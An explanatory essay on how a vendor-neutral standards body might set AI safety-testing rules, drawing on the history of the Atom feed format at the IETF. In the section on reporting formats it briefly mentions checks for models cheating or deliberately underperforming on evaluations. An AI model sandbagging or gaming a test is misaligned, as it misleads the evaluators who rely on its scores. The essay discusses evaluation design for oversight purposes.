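# Open, vendor-neutral standards bodies for AI safety testing, and what the Atom web standard suggests about them

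## What a shared safety-testing standard would be

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, run these evaluations before they release a model. Government institutes and independent laboratories run them too, and each tester uses its own methods. Consistent practices for this work "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments issued in January 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency. A reader who sees two companies' scores for the same danger often cannot tell whether they are comparable.

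Other industries have dealt with this kind of trouble through standards bodies, organisations that produce agreed technical documents for others to follow. One precedent is Atom, a format for web feeds that competing firms and volunteers designed in public from 2003. A feed is a machine-readable list of a website's latest entries, which other programs fetch to check for updates. Atom's founders wanted the format to be "implemented by everybody" and "100% vendor neutral", meaning that no single supplier would own it, control it or tilt it in its own favour. They wrote a specification, a document exact enough that two parties working separately can build things that fit together. A specification for testing would let two parties run the same test. Whether a body like Atom's could write one for rival AI developers depends on what a safety test consists of and how much of it the document would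 specify.

### One test from start to finish

A capture-the-flag test measures hacking skill. The organiser hides a short string of text, the flag, somewhere on a computer, and the player has to find it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, publishes software for running evaluations. Its *Tutorial* sets up a capture-the-flag test in about two dozen lines of code.

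Each challenge consists of a written prompt and some files, which the software copies into a sandbox, a machine where the model can run commands without affecting anything outside it. The prompt asks the model to explore the system, find a flag in a given format and submit it.

Next the evaluator chooses the model. Its name alone doesn't fully identify what was tested, because the same model can run with more or less reasoning effort, through different providers, and with its safeguards on or off. Evaluators should record all of this, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union. Safeguards matter a good deal because a model that refuses to hack scores zero on a hacking test, even if it could have done well.

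A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software around the model during a test that lets it act, and it handles prompts, tools, memory, retries and scoring. In UK AISI's example, the harness gives the model a command shell and Python, then runs it in a loop where it reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. The model may submit up to three answers to a challenge, and the run stops after thirty messages.

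The model passes a challenge if the flag appears in its submitted answer. Few safety questions have answers that a program can check this simply. Elsewhere in the same tutorial, UK AISI uses a language model to grade the quality of cybersecurity advice. The model under test grades its own answers unless the evaluator names a different grader.

The last step is the report, in which someone reduces the software's log of every run to a figure. UK AISI's *InterCode* describes the full version of the test, which has 78 challenges from picoCTF, a hacking contest for students, so a model that solved 39 would score 50%. The full version allows fifty messages per conversation by default, while the tutorial allows thirty. A model that tends to need forty would do well under the first limit and badly under the second, yet both reports could accurately describe a capture-the-flag test with three attempts.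 Such gaps occur in practice. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that scored 63.7 and 48.8 on the same benchmark under different harnesses.

Even a carefully reported 50% is not by itself a finding about safety. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "evaluation" for a particular test and "assessment" for the broader judgement about risk, which may also draw on documents and interviews. The test setup also has to suit the claim. To find out the most a model can do, an evaluator should give it the best tools a capable user would have. To compare two models, the evaluator should give both the same tools and budget. To find out whether safeguards hold, the evaluator should attack them as a determined adversary would.

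### Four things a standard could fix

People who call for a "testing standard" may have in mind a common way of writing up results, a common way of running a test, a list of tests that every developer must run, or a result that every developer must reach. These ask very different things of a company. The capture-the-flag test can illustrate all four, in clauses that come from no existing document. A clause on the reporting format might read:

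> The evaluator shall state the model and version, the harness and tools, the number of attempts, the message limit, whether safeguards were on, and the share of challenges solved.

A company could comply with this by running any test, even a poor one, and describing it in the agreed structure. Batzner and colleagues have built something close to it, a schema (a fixed list of fields) covering who ran a test, on which model, under what settings and with what result. Their own collection spans 22,235 models and 31 reporting formats, which shows why a common structure is needed. One field records whether a lower score is better, since 0.31 is good on a toxicity measure but poor on a coding test. Where two evaluators got different scores for the same model, the database keeps both and shows the conditions beside them, without marking either as correct. Few fields are compulsory, because Batzner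 and colleagues wanted to include existing results that had gaps. In the field list that *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reproduces, the name of the evaluation is compulsory and the time of the run is optional. OpenAI would ask for much more, including the claim under test, the budget in tokens and money, and the checks for cheating or deliberate underperformance.

Atom is a standard at this level. It requires a feed to have a title, an identifier and the time of its last update, but lets publishers write what they like.

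A clause on the test method goes further:

> The evaluator shall run all 78 challenges in the reference sandbox, with a command shell and Python, and shall allow three submissions and fifty messages per challenge. The evaluator shall count a challenge as solved only if a submitted answer contains the flag.

Two laboratories that followed this clause with the same model and settings should get nearly the same number, with small differences because a model's output varies somewhat from run to run. Much of the existing guidance is looser. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to score every model under comparison the same way, but lets them adapt prompts and settings to each model to find out what it can do at its best. They must then document what they changed and why. Two careful evaluators could follow its whole guide and still report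 different scores, so it is not a specification in the strict sense. The guide also leaves tests of AI agents, such as capture-the-flag, largely to other documents.

NIST's voluntary AI Technology Evaluation programme standardizes more of the test. According to Defense One (2026), the agency supplies blind test data, common metrics and common scoring, starting with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. However, OpenAI points out that a standardized harness can understate a model's ability if it leaves out a feature that helps the model do the task.

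A clause on the required set of tests decides whether anybody has to look in the first place:

> Before releasing a general-purpose model, the developer shall run the capture-the-flag test and every other test listed in the annex.

China has a standard that works partly in this way. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, it sets out 31 categories of safety risk and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

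That leaves the pass mark:

> The developer shall not release a model that solves more than 20% of the challenges with its safeguards on.

A high score on this test is a failure. The figure of 20% is arbitrary, and any replacement would have to be justified on grounds outside the test, since somebody has to decide how much hacking help the public should be able to get. The Chinese standard does set figures. A service must refuse at least 95% of 300 sampled questions that it ought to refuse, and at most 5% of 300 legitimate ones. The 5% limit stops a company from passing by refusing everything. Somebody also has to define what counts towards the percentage. An earlier Chinese text, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, defines its "sampling qualified rate" as the share of samples that contain none of 31 listed risks.

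A standard can set a pass mark, even a demanding one, without being legally binding. Tech Jacks Solutions lists the Chinese standard as recommended, whereas a separate standard on labelling AI-generated content is mandatory.

A pass mark, however, needs a fixed test method. If developers could choose their own message limit, one whose model solved 22% of the challenges could cut the limit from fifty to thirty and perhaps score low enough to pass. A standards body could still agree on a reporting format without setting a pass mark. This is a reason to keep measuring and judging separate, although other classifications divide standards differently. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), for instance, groups measurement standards with product-testing standards because they overlap so much.

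### Compatibility standards and safety requirements

Standards also differ in why people follow them. A compatibility standard lets products or data work together, so each adopter gains when others adopt it. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, give the example of railway track, where no train can use a route built from pieces of different gauges. A safety requirement is a rule on what a firm must test, or on what result is acceptable, and it can cost the firm that follows it. Roberts and Ziosi observe that industry develops compatibility standards with little outside encouragement, while standards against harm to other people typically need a push from regulation, reputation or commerce.

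Atom is a compatibility standard. A publisher who adopts it reaches every feed reader that supports it, and each new publisher makes those readers more useful. Required tests and pass marks for AI are safety requirements, since they can delay or stop a release. Reporting formats and test methods are harder to classify. Developers have some of the same incentive to adopt a shared reporting format that publishers had to adopt a feed format, because each additional user makes everyone's results easier to compare, but a developer with a weak score may not want the comparison. The incentive is probably also weaker than it was for feeds. Roberts and Ziosi find comparatively little demand for compatibility standards in advanced AI, because one company's models seldom have to work with another's.

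Either kind of standard may need conformity assessment, which means checking, often by an outside party, that something meets a specification. How hard this is depends on what the standard specifies. For a reporting format, a program can do much of the checking. Batzner and colleagues' software checks each new record for missing fields and wrong data types, though it would not catch a false score in the right format. To check a pass mark, an assessor would need access to the model or would have to trust the developer's logs. In the European Union, a company that meets a standard from the official European bodies will also gain a "presumption of conformity" with the AI Act, which means it is treated as meeting the corresponding legal duty unless somebody shows otherwise.

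### Who might write it

An open body would work like the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardized Atom. The IETF has no formal membership, so anyone may take part, and the chairs of each group judge whether the participants have reached rough consensus. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a company-run body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that SAFA is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator of US brokerage firms. A standard could also come from formal international bodies such as ISO and IEC, whose joint AI committee brings together national delegations with equal votes. Or governments could set the standard themselves. *The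 strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress under which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up an evaluations regime and the government could block dangerous models.

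## How Atom became an internet standard

When work on Atom began in 2003, RSS was already the usual format for web feeds, but several incompatible formats shared the name. Netscape published the first in March 1999 and a revision that July. In June 2000 UserLand Software, a maker of publishing tools, released its own version, numbered 0.91 like Netscape's revision. A third group of developers then produced a different version. People disagreed on whether RSS stood for RDF Site Summary, Rich Site Summary or Really Simple Syndication. By 2003 most newcomers picked RSS 2.0, UserLand's latest version, and it worked well enough for most weblogs.

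RSS 2.0 gave publishers no way to indicate whether a title was HTML or plain text. If a post was titled `Stop using <b>`, a feed reader that treated titles as plain text would show it correctly, but one that treated them as HTML would read `<b>` as an instruction to switch to bold type and leave it out of the displayed title. The specification was also unclear about whether an item could have more than one attached file. The two common interfaces for programs that wrote to weblogs, Blogger's and MetaWeblog, also worked poorly.

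Developers could not fix the basics within RSS because the RSS 2.0 specification froze the format "for all practical purposes", apart from clarifications. Anyone who wanted further changes had to write an add-on module or start a new format under a new name. Informal cooperation had also become difficult, because arguments about feed formats regularly turned abusive.

### The wiki and its four aims

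On 16 June 2003 Sam Ruby, an IBM engineer, posted *Anatomy of a Well Formed Log Entry* and invited others to improve it on a wiki. He proposed that a weblog entry must have an author, a creation date, a permanent link and some content. Comment counts, revision histories and sponsored links would be extensions. He ruled out discussion of the file format for the time being, which postponed arguments over syntax until people who had built rival tools could agree on what they were describing.

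Hundreds of developers and publishers joined in, according to the RSS Advisory Board (2023), which maintains the RSS 2.0 specification. The wiki grew to more than 1,500 pages. Participants voted on everything, and spent four months choosing the name Atom over Pie, Echo, Wingnut, Phaistos and several dozen others.

The project set out its aims within its first two weeks, in a roadmap on its wiki. *Echo* (Bellver, 2003) quoted the roadmap on 27 June 2003, when Echo was still the working name. Besides vendor neutrality and universal adoption, the roadmap called for a format that was "freely extensible by anybody" and "cleanly and thoroughly specified".

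Firms signed up quickly. Google's weblog service, Blogger, endorsed the effort on 24 June, eight days after Ruby's post, and expected to support the result in its products (*The future of blogging APIs?*, 2003). By October some sixty companies and more than 170 individual developers had pledged support, according to Cover Pages (2003), an online reference on markup standards. A later copy of the Atom wiki's *Project Roadmap* lists 92 companies and products, including direct competitors such as Blogger, Movable Type, LiveJournal and WordPress. Signatories were answering the question "Do you plan to be Atom Enabled?", so they were stating an intention to support an unfinished format, and signing required nothing further of them. Some endorsements were conditional. Mark Bernstein promised that Tinderbox, a note-taking program, would support the format "if this gets any traction".

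The wiki was less good at reaching decisions. As early as 25 June 2003, Beckett (2003) complained in *Have your pie and eat it* that the wiki's goals, process and structure were unclear. Beckett preferred a mailing list, where readers can follow how a decision was made and past discussion is much harder to alter. The group did produce a draft, Atom 0.3, that developers could build on, and by May 2004 it had been stable for about six months. But Ruby had by then concluded that openness was not enough and that the project needed a way to make the hard decisions.

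### Choosing between the W3C and the IETF

Two standards bodies were willing to host the work on Atom. Participants first suggested the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in June 2003, and in February 2004 Ruby and others began drafting a charter for a working group there. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a membership organisation with more than sixty full-time staff, got involved late. In May 2004 the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which consists of the directors of the IETF's technical areas, was about to decide on the new group. Ruby wrote in *Atom at W3C?* (2004) that it held off mainly because of comments from Eric Miller of the W3C.

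Miller and colleagues made their case in New York on 18 May. W3C's *Minutes from Atom discussion, New York City, 18 May 2004* (2004) record the Atom side's worry about timing. Ruby wanted a finished standard in the first half of 2005, but Miller could not start a group before the end of June and guessed that it would then need twelve months.

Bob Wyman, of the feed-search company PubSub, feared that some W3C members who favoured RSS would join the group to vote that Atom shouldn't exist. He argued that a chair at the IETF could tell such people to go and work on RSS. Miller answered that W3C members' vote on whether to create a group takes place outside the group itself. Still, the draft W3C charter, *Atom Project*, provided for a vote inside the group if consensus failed. David Orchard, another participant, considered this a strength, because the losing side in a W3C vote can appeal and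 have its opinion recorded.

The W3C also had a policy of seeking standards that anyone could implement without paying patent royalties, and Ruby liked its clarity. The draft W3C charter included plans for test suites for the format and the protocol, which the IETF charter did not, but each participant would be expected to give about a day a week for a year.

In *First Choice* (2004), Ruby favored the IETF, both for the earlier start and because it is open by design. A W3C group can choose to work in public but doesn't have to, which exposes its chair to accusations of bias and gives critics less chance of redress.

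The community met on 2 June at Sun Microsystems' campus in California. Tim Bray, a Sun employee who had helped create XML, the markup language on which both RSS and Atom are based, took notes (Bray 2004). Mark Nottingham, who edited the Atom drafts, argued that the IETF could more easily stop a single determined obstructor, while the W3C's search for consensus might drag on in a field with so many old quarrels. The attendees then held an IETF-style hum, in which people hum for the option they prefer and the chair compares the volume. They strongly favoured the IETF.

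The IESG created the working group on 16 June 2004. A poll on the wiki closed a week later with eighteen names for the IETF and two for the W3C, according to the Atom wiki's *IETF versus W3C vote* (2004). Three of the eighteen noted that they had preferred something else and were going along for the sake of consensus. The choice was closer than those numbers suggest. Bray told Hicks (2004), in *Alternate News Feed Supporters Stick with IETF*, that "it could easily have gone the other way". Even Dave Winer, the best-known champion of RSS, had proposed merging the two formats through an open IETF group, as reported in Internet News' *Merger For Rival RSS/ATOM Formats?*

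### What the charter promised

An IETF charter defines what a working group may produce. Under the charter in the IESG's *WG Action* (2004), the Atom working group was to produce two documents, one specifying a feed format based on experience with RSS and the other an editing protocol that would let any writing program create, change and delete posts on any compatible server. The group could not take up a second format or protocol unless the IESG agreed to change the charter. Bray and Paul Hoffman became chairs, and Ruby became secretary.

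None of the four aims appears in the charter in the words of the roadmap, and two of them have no real counterpart there.

| Roadmap aim, June 2003 | Nearest promise in the charter, June 2004 |
|---|---|
| "100% vendor neutral" | None. The charter does not mention vendors. |
| "implemented by everybody" | An "interoperable format and corresponding protocol", with no target for adoption |
| "freely extensible by anybody" | "clear extensibility mechanisms and constraints upon them" |
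| "cleanly and thoroughly specified" | Required elements that readers can identify unambiguously, and conformance levels for different types of software |

Vendor neutrality therefore depended on the IETF's general rules, which let anyone take part and give companies no vote. It also depended on who would control the text afterwards. When the IETF published the format, Nottingham said that IETF publication meant nobody could dispute who owned the document, the text was stable, and people understood the process for changing it, though publication alone did not make a specification good. He added that developers miss those things whether they are dealing with one person or a huge company.

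The aim of universal adoption had no such support. The IETF publishes specifications and cannot make anybody use them.

### From a proposal to a published standard

At the June meeting, Hoffman told the newcomers that the IETF's basic rule was to do everything official on the mailing list, not on a wiki or in a meeting room. Anyone could subscribe, and about 250 people already had.

A participant who wanted to change the draft wrote a proposal called a Pace, a wiki page that gave a rationale, the exact words to add or delete, and the likely effects. Ulsberg (2007), a member who later recommended the method to another group, recalled that the chairs posted a list of issues each week and steered discussion towards it. The effort of writing a Pace kept out many poorly thought-out suggestions.

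The group's insistence on finished replacement text also helped against obstruction, because it made objecting more work. *Camera-Ready Copy and the Social Denial-of-Service Attack* (2005) compares a bad-faith objector to an attacker who floods a website with requests. A one-line objection may take hours to answer. Presumably, the rule also burdens a sincere critic who can see a fault but has no time to draft a remedy.

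After some days of argument, one of the chairs announced which proposals seemed to have consensus and invited objections. By mid-July 2004 the group had accepted about a dozen proposals and rejected about a dozen. In a couple of cases, members said the chairs had misjudged the consensus.

The chairs were judging rough consensus. The IETF's fullest account of that rule is RFC 7282, which Pete Resnick wrote in 2014, years after Atom. (RFC stands for "Request for Comments", the series in which the IETF publishes its documents.) In Resnick's account, a chair should look for unanswered objections rather than count supporters. The group has to understand and weigh each objection but does not have to accommodate it. If a hundred people are in favour and five are against, the group may still lack rough consensus if the five have found a technical flaw that nobody has answered. A large number of opponents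 need not block a document if the group has dealt with their arguments. On this view, a hum helps a chair find out where the objections are, and the discussion continues from there.

Once a working group finishes a draft, the IESG issues a last call, which invites comments from the whole IETF. The last call for the Atom format ran from 20 April to 4 May 2005. Members of the IESG then review the text, and any of them can enter a "Discuss", an objection that holds up approval until the working group resolves it.

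The IETF's record of the draft in *The Atom Syndication Format* (2005) shows that three people objected to it. Sam Hartman pointed out that the draft let publishers encrypt a feed without protecting it against alteration. An attacker could then change the feed in predictable ways without being able to read it, which most people would not expect. Russ Housley found the section on digital signatures too vague for two programs to work together. Ted Hardie wanted clearer wording on how software turns an international web identifier into an address it can fetch. Hartman and Housley withdrew their objections in July, and Hardie withdrew his on 16 August, when the group submitted its last draft. The IESG approved the format the next day.

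A participant who believes a chair has misjudged consensus can appeal to the area director, then to the IESG, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, a separate IETF committee. Ruby had this kind of appeal in mind when he compared the two bodies.

### The dispute over duplicate IDs

An argument over one sentence shows how these steps worked in practice. The argument was about whether one feed could contain two entries with the same ID. Every Atom entry has an ID that stays the same when the publisher edits the entry, so that a feed reader can recognise an entry it has already shown.

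Early drafts did not address whether a feed could contain several entries with the same ID. *PaceRepeatIdInDocument*, a proposal on the Atom wiki based on the January 2005 draft, would have allowed this so that a feed could show successive versions of an entry. Bray, as chair, judged that the group had rejected the proposal. The 19 April draft then banned duplicates, and the IESG sent it to last call.

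On 4 May, as the last call ended, Bray wrote in *Last Atom Issue* (2005) that duplicates were the only material question left. Just after midnight he tried to reverse his own ruling. He had been talking to Wyman, whose company, PubSub, published earthquake reports and reissued them whenever it learned more about an earthquake's strength or location. Wyman had been insisting that PubSub could not use Atom if the ban on duplicates stayed.

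Bray said he was writing as a participant rather than as co-chair. He had reread the earlier debate and was unimpressed, finding a few votes against duplicates but very little technical argument. The most common objection was that software would mishandle duplicates. Bray doubted this, since a program could show the latest version or all of them. If the group kept the ban, he expected people who had a use for duplicates to choose RSS, invent ugly workarounds or ignore the rule. He thought allowing duplicates would probably do less harm than forbidding them.

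Dave (2005) replied in *I'm -1 on PaceAllowDuplicateIDs*, where "-1" means a vote against. He wrote that the group was supposed to standardize current practice, and that the best current practice, which existing software relied on, was to give every entry its own ID. He also thought Bray had misdescribed the earthquake case. In his view, each report is a separate event and should have a separate ID, and a publisher who wants to link several reports about one earthquake can add an extension identifying the earthquake.

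Another member proposed a compromise on the Atom wiki that would let a feed contain duplicates only if the entries came from different source feeds. This dealt with a security problem for services that merge many feeds into one, since a malicious publisher could copy somebody else's IDs into its own feed. Bray opposed the compromise because he found it complicated and it did not give PubSub what it needed.

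The final standard allows a feed to contain multiple entries with the same ID. According to W3C's *Two entries with the same id*, a help page for software that checks feeds, these represent the same entry, their dates should differ, and a program may display all of them or only some.

By Resnick's account of rough consensus, the group was right to reopen the matter, because hardly anyone had argued for the objections behind the first decision. But the process looks less neutral here than it does on paper, since a chair who had ruled on a question was now campaigning on it, prompted by one large implementer that might otherwise stay away. A chair who states that they are speaking as an individual participant discloses the conflict but doesn't remove it. A second chair helps more, because someone else can then judge the result.

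### A small core and extensions

Dave's suggestion for earthquakes relied on Atom's main design rule, that the specification requires a few things of everybody and leaves the rest to extensions. The rule goes back to Ruby's first post, and the charter made it an instruction. The charter's final text, in the IETF's *Atom Publishing Format and Protocol (atompub)*, leaves "all but the most basic, generic metadata and functions" to extensions and puts writing those extensions outside the group's work.

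A minimal entry looks like this:

```xml
<entry>
  <title>Flood warning lifted</title>
  <id>tag:example.org,2005:news-118</id>
  <updated>2005-12-01T09:30:00Z</updated>
  <author><name>A. Editor</name></author>
  <link href="http://example.org/news/118"/>
</entry>
```

Every entry must have exactly one title (which may be empty), one ID and one date of last update. It must also name an author, unless the feed or the entry's original source does. If the entry has no content of its own, as here, it must link to a page that does. An entry needs a summary only if its content is stored elsewhere or is not text, such as an image.

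A publisher can add elements to Atom's standard set, such as one for an earthquake's magnitude, under a separate name of its own. A program that does not recognise an added element must keep processing the feed and may ignore the element. So PubSub could have published magnitudes without asking anyone, and ordinary feed readers would still have shown the reports.

Atom's core is small but stricter than RSS. Ruby went through the entry element by element and proposed making optional parts of RSS compulsory in Atom, and implicit parts explicit. Each compulsory element adds a little work for every publisher but gives every feed reader something to rely on. Much of the group's arguing was about how to balance the two, using the IETF's fixed terms MUST, SHOULD and MAY.

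The dispute over summaries was typical. The April 2005 draft required a summary whenever an entry had no content. *PaceOptionalSummary*, on the Atom wiki, proposed dropping this requirement because many publishers already issued title-only feeds and there was little reason to forbid them. A rival proposal on the wiki accepted that such feeds had to be legal, but called for the specification to say that publishers SHOULD supply some text, because at least one existing program discarded entries without it. The published standard gave neither side quite what it had asked for. It does not treat a missing summary in such an entry as an error, but it includes a paragraph of advice recommending that publishers include a summary.

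### What the process cost

By Bray's count, it took 17,944 email messages to produce the feed format. That is more than thirty a day for a year and a half, if all of them were sent between the group's creation and the format's publication. In July 2004 Bray was delighted by how polite people were, but dismayed that no women were active in the group. In March 2006, however, he wrote that some participants had behaved badly enough to drive others away, and that he and Hoffman had warned, lectured and repeatedly banned people. One member had called him "criminally insane" over an issue so trivial that he could no longer remember it.

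The IESG's *Protocol Action* (2005), which announced the approval, acknowledges that some members remained "unenthusiastic" about parts of the document even after all that argument. The chairs were confident of at least rough consensus on the document as a whole. But the most contested parts could reach only "very rough consensus", because people differed on basic questions of design and each could point to some version of RSS as a model. Members had also continued to disagree about which items belonged in the core and which should be extensions.

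The format nevertheless kept fairly close to its schedule.

| Step for the feed format | Planned in the charter | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | June 2004 | 9 July 2004 |
| Last call | March 2005 | 20 April 2005 |
| Submission to the IESG | April 2005 | 5 April 2005 |
| IESG approval | No date | 17 August 2005 |
| Publication as RFC 4287 | No date | December 2005 |

Submission came before the last call because the area director reviewed the text first and asked for corrections. Speed had been one of the main arguments for choosing the IETF, but the advantage turned out to be small at best. Miller had guessed that the W3C would finish in July or August 2005, which is when the IESG approved the format, though the W3C might also have taken longer than he guessed.

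The IETF published the editing protocol much later, as RFC 5023 in October 2007, although the charter had scheduled it to reach the IESG with the format in April 2005. The volume of argument doesn't seem to explain the delay, since the protocol had generated only 4,361 messages by March 2006. The group then closed, having finished both documents. By then, developers had shown that separate implementations of them worked together, according to *the end of the atompub wg* (2007).

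Bray called the process slow, bureaucratic and tedious, but still thought it had been the right choice. He considered a formal standards organisation appropriate under three conditions: there is a substantial body of earlier work, people have a fair idea of what succeeds and what fails, and relations are too bad for informal cooperation to work. He was judging his own project, but the facts largely support his view. Developers had several years of experience with the various versions of RSS and mostly agreed on what a feed should contain, but they could not discuss it civilly. The first two conditions gave the group something to agree on, and only the third called for a formal procedure. Bray compared that procedure to the courts, which nobody enjoys using but which are better than the alternative.

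## How widely Atom was adopted

Nearly all feed-reading software supported Atom, which came close to the founders' aim of a format "implemented by everybody". But most publishers stayed with RSS, and Atom's editing protocol never caught on outside a few niches.

### Software that reads Atom

The large firms first backed different formats. Google offered only Atom feeds from Blogger, while Microsoft was building RSS into Internet Explorer 7 and Windows Vista. *IETF Signs Off on Atom* (Vaas, 2005) reported on the day the IESG approved the format that Google was now giving Blogger users both formats, and that other major publishers had begun to embrace both. Microsoft's browser could also read both on release.

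In March 2006 Bray noted that a general-purpose feed reader had to handle three versions of RSS as well as Atom, and predicted that nearly all software would read Atom within a year. Nobody seems to have counted how much software did, but the prediction eventually proved right. In *Web Feeds in 2026*, Nottingham (2026) tells site owners to pick either format because "consuming software will support both". This is one expert's judgement, and Nottingham co-edited the Atom format, but developers of feed readers had a clear reason to support both formats, since a reader that couldn't open Atom feeds would have failed on many Blogger sites.

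RSS support continued for the same reason. The developer of the feed reader Elfeed had to write one parser for Atom and another for RSS, and make both handle broken feeds. In *Atom vs. RSS* (2013), the developer calls Atom by far the better specification and wishes RSS didn't exist. For people who write feed readers, then, Atom added another format to support instead of clearing up the confusion of formats.

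### Sites that publish it

Several people have counted feeds since 2008, each in a different way. In the earliest count, from August 2008, the feed directory Syndic8 listed 86,496 Atom feeds and 438,102 RSS feeds.

Felder (2016), in *How Many Websites Provide RSS / Web Syndication Feeds*, searched 1.82 billion web pages that the non-profit Common Crawl had collected in November 2015. Felder counted the links in each page's code that tell software where to find a feed, so a blog with a thousand pages could count a thousand times.

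Of 16.5 million home pages from April 2023, 37.8% linked to an RSS feed and 4.5% to an Atom feed, according to a reply in pawelgrzybek's forum thread *What is the most popular feed format*. The figures are based on data from HTTP Archive, a project that records how web pages are built.

Nottingham's survey is the newest of the three web surveys and the only one that opened the feeds themselves. It covered those of the 500,000 most popular sites that Common Crawl had visited, and found 534,195 working feeds, about 412,000 RSS and 122,000 Atom.

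| Date | Source | What was counted | Atom's share of RSS and Atom combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | Syndic8 | Feeds in a directory | 16% |
| November 2015 | Felder | Feed links on all pages | 20% |
| April 2023 | pawelgrzybek's thread | Home pages with a feed link | 11% |
| May 2026 | Nottingham | Working feeds on popular sites | 23% |

These numbers are not good evidence of a trend. Another reply in the 2023 thread gives a figure of about 13%, based on a one-in-ten sample of home pages from the following month and counting links instead of pages. Nottingham warns that AI agents wrote the code for the 2026 survey and that he has not reviewed every line. In his notes on that code, *Web Feed Survey*, he also explains that it counts each blog on blogspot.com, Blogger's domain, as a separate site. This may raise Atom's share, since Blogger was an early supporter of Atom. In all the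 counts, RSS is well ahead, and Atom's share is somewhere between a tenth and a quarter.

The RSS Advisory Board wrote in 2023 that "millions of feeds" used Atom. However, many Atom and RSS feeds are no longer active. Only 38% of the feeds in Nottingham's survey showed any sign of an update within the previous year.

### Why RSS survived

In his March 2006 talk, Bray called RSS good enough and was "pretty sure" there would still be many RSS feeds in a decade or two. Twenty years later, RSS 2.0 alone makes up 71% of the feeds that Nottingham found. Bray also thought that once every reader could handle Atom, it would look very attractive to anyone who wanted to produce only one format. Most publishers do seem to have settled on one format, since Nottingham found only 127 sampled pages that offered the same feed in both, but they usually chose RSS.

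I think the wide support for Atom in feed readers partly explains this.

Once feed readers could show either format, a publisher with a working RSS feed gained little by switching to Atom unless it had run into one of the flaws in RSS. Switching also risked losing existing subscribers, who might not move to the new feed. Elfeed's developer made Atom the main feed of the blog that carried *Atom vs. RSS*, but kept the RSS feed because so many people still used it.

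Many site owners probably never chose a format. Publishing systems such as WordPress create feeds automatically, and WordPress's default is RSS 2.0. Nottingham suspects that automatic feeds are a major reason so many are stale or empty, since publishers may not know they exist. A few software makers' default settings may therefore have affected the shares in the table more than the merits of either specification did.

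Podcasters used RSS rather than Atom mainly because of timing. RSS 2.0 let publishers attach audio files to entries, and podcasters were already using it while the Atom group was still arguing over drafts. Apple added a podcast directory to iTunes in June 2005, less than two months before the IESG approved Atom, and told podcasters to supply RSS 2.0 with some Apple extensions. Atom entries can carry audio files too, but podcasters who wanted to reach Apple's audience needed RSS.

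Research on other internet standards fits this account. In *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, Thaler and Aboba (2008) compared eight cases for the Internet Architecture Board, none of them Atom. They concluded that a new protocol's early success depends mainly on whether it meets a real need and whether early adopters benefit before everyone else joins in. Technical quality usually mattered much less. Atom did well on early benefits, since a site could add an Atom feed without asking anyone, but less well on need, because RSS already worked for most weblogs.

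McQuistin and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, looked for statistical patterns in 155 RFCs that experts had labelled as widely deployed or not. RFCs were more likely to be widely deployed if they had no established rival or if they added value to existing protocols. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the analysis tested about fifty factors and accepted any result that had a 10% or lower probability of arising by chance, so around five could have passed by luck.

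### The publishing protocol

Bray thought the editing protocol was more important than the feed format. RSS was good enough for reading, but the existing interfaces for writing to weblogs were poor, so he expected the protocol to "drag the data format behind it". Instead, the format spread further than the protocol.

Google was probably the protocol's biggest user. Its Google Data interfaces (GData), based on an early draft of the protocol, let outside programs read and change information in Google's services. Bray wrote in *So Lame* (2007) that GData had been "far from being an interoperable drop-in implementation" at a testing event that April, although Google's engineers said they intended to follow the protocol properly.

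Microsoft wavered over whether to use the protocol. In June 2007 Dare Obasanjo, one of its developers, published a list of problems with the protocol and said the company would probably standardize on a different one. Joe Gregorio, who co-edited the protocol, replied in *In which we narrowly save Dare from inventing his own publishing protocol* (2007) that Obasanjo had misunderstood it. He wrote that an Atom entry was a document, but Obasanjo was treating it as an envelope for any kind of data. Bray soon added a note to his own post saying that Microsoft seemed likely to join after all. By April 2009, according to a reader's comment on Gregorio's blog, Microsoft was moving all its Live Services interfaces to the protocol.

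Support from smaller projects was patchy. WordPress had been on the Atom wiki's list of supporters, but in June 2007 someone on the WordPress developers' mailing list asked whether the protocol had been dead since December 2003. Angove (2007) answered in *Atom Publishing Protocol work* that the fifteenth draft had come out a week or two earlier.

In April 2009, eighteen months after the IETF published the protocol, Gregorio wrote a post entitled *The Atom Publishing Protocol is a failure* (2009). He withdrew the verdict almost at once, calling it hyperbole, and said instead that adoption had fallen short of his hopes. His explanation was that web browsers had improved so much that they undercut the original reasons for the protocol:

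- The designers had expected people to write in separate desktop programs, which would need a common way to talk to servers. Much of that work had moved into the browser.
- They had wanted people to be able to write offline, for example on a plane. Internet access had since spread, and other tools could handle offline work.
- They had wanted a common format for moving information between services. JSON, a simpler format derived from the browser language JavaScript, had turned out to be better for plain data because it matches the structures that programs already use.

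The last point recalls the argument with Obasanjo. Atom suited documents, and many developers wanted to move data that weren't documents.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether the cause was technical. Sylvain Hellegouarch argued that large services such as Facebook and Twitter did not want to make their data easy for others to collect and combine. Obasanjo replied that both already offered extensive interfaces and could have built them on the protocol, but chose not to. Both explanations may be partly right. JSON was easier to use, and a dominant service had little to gain from an interface that worked equally well with its competitors.

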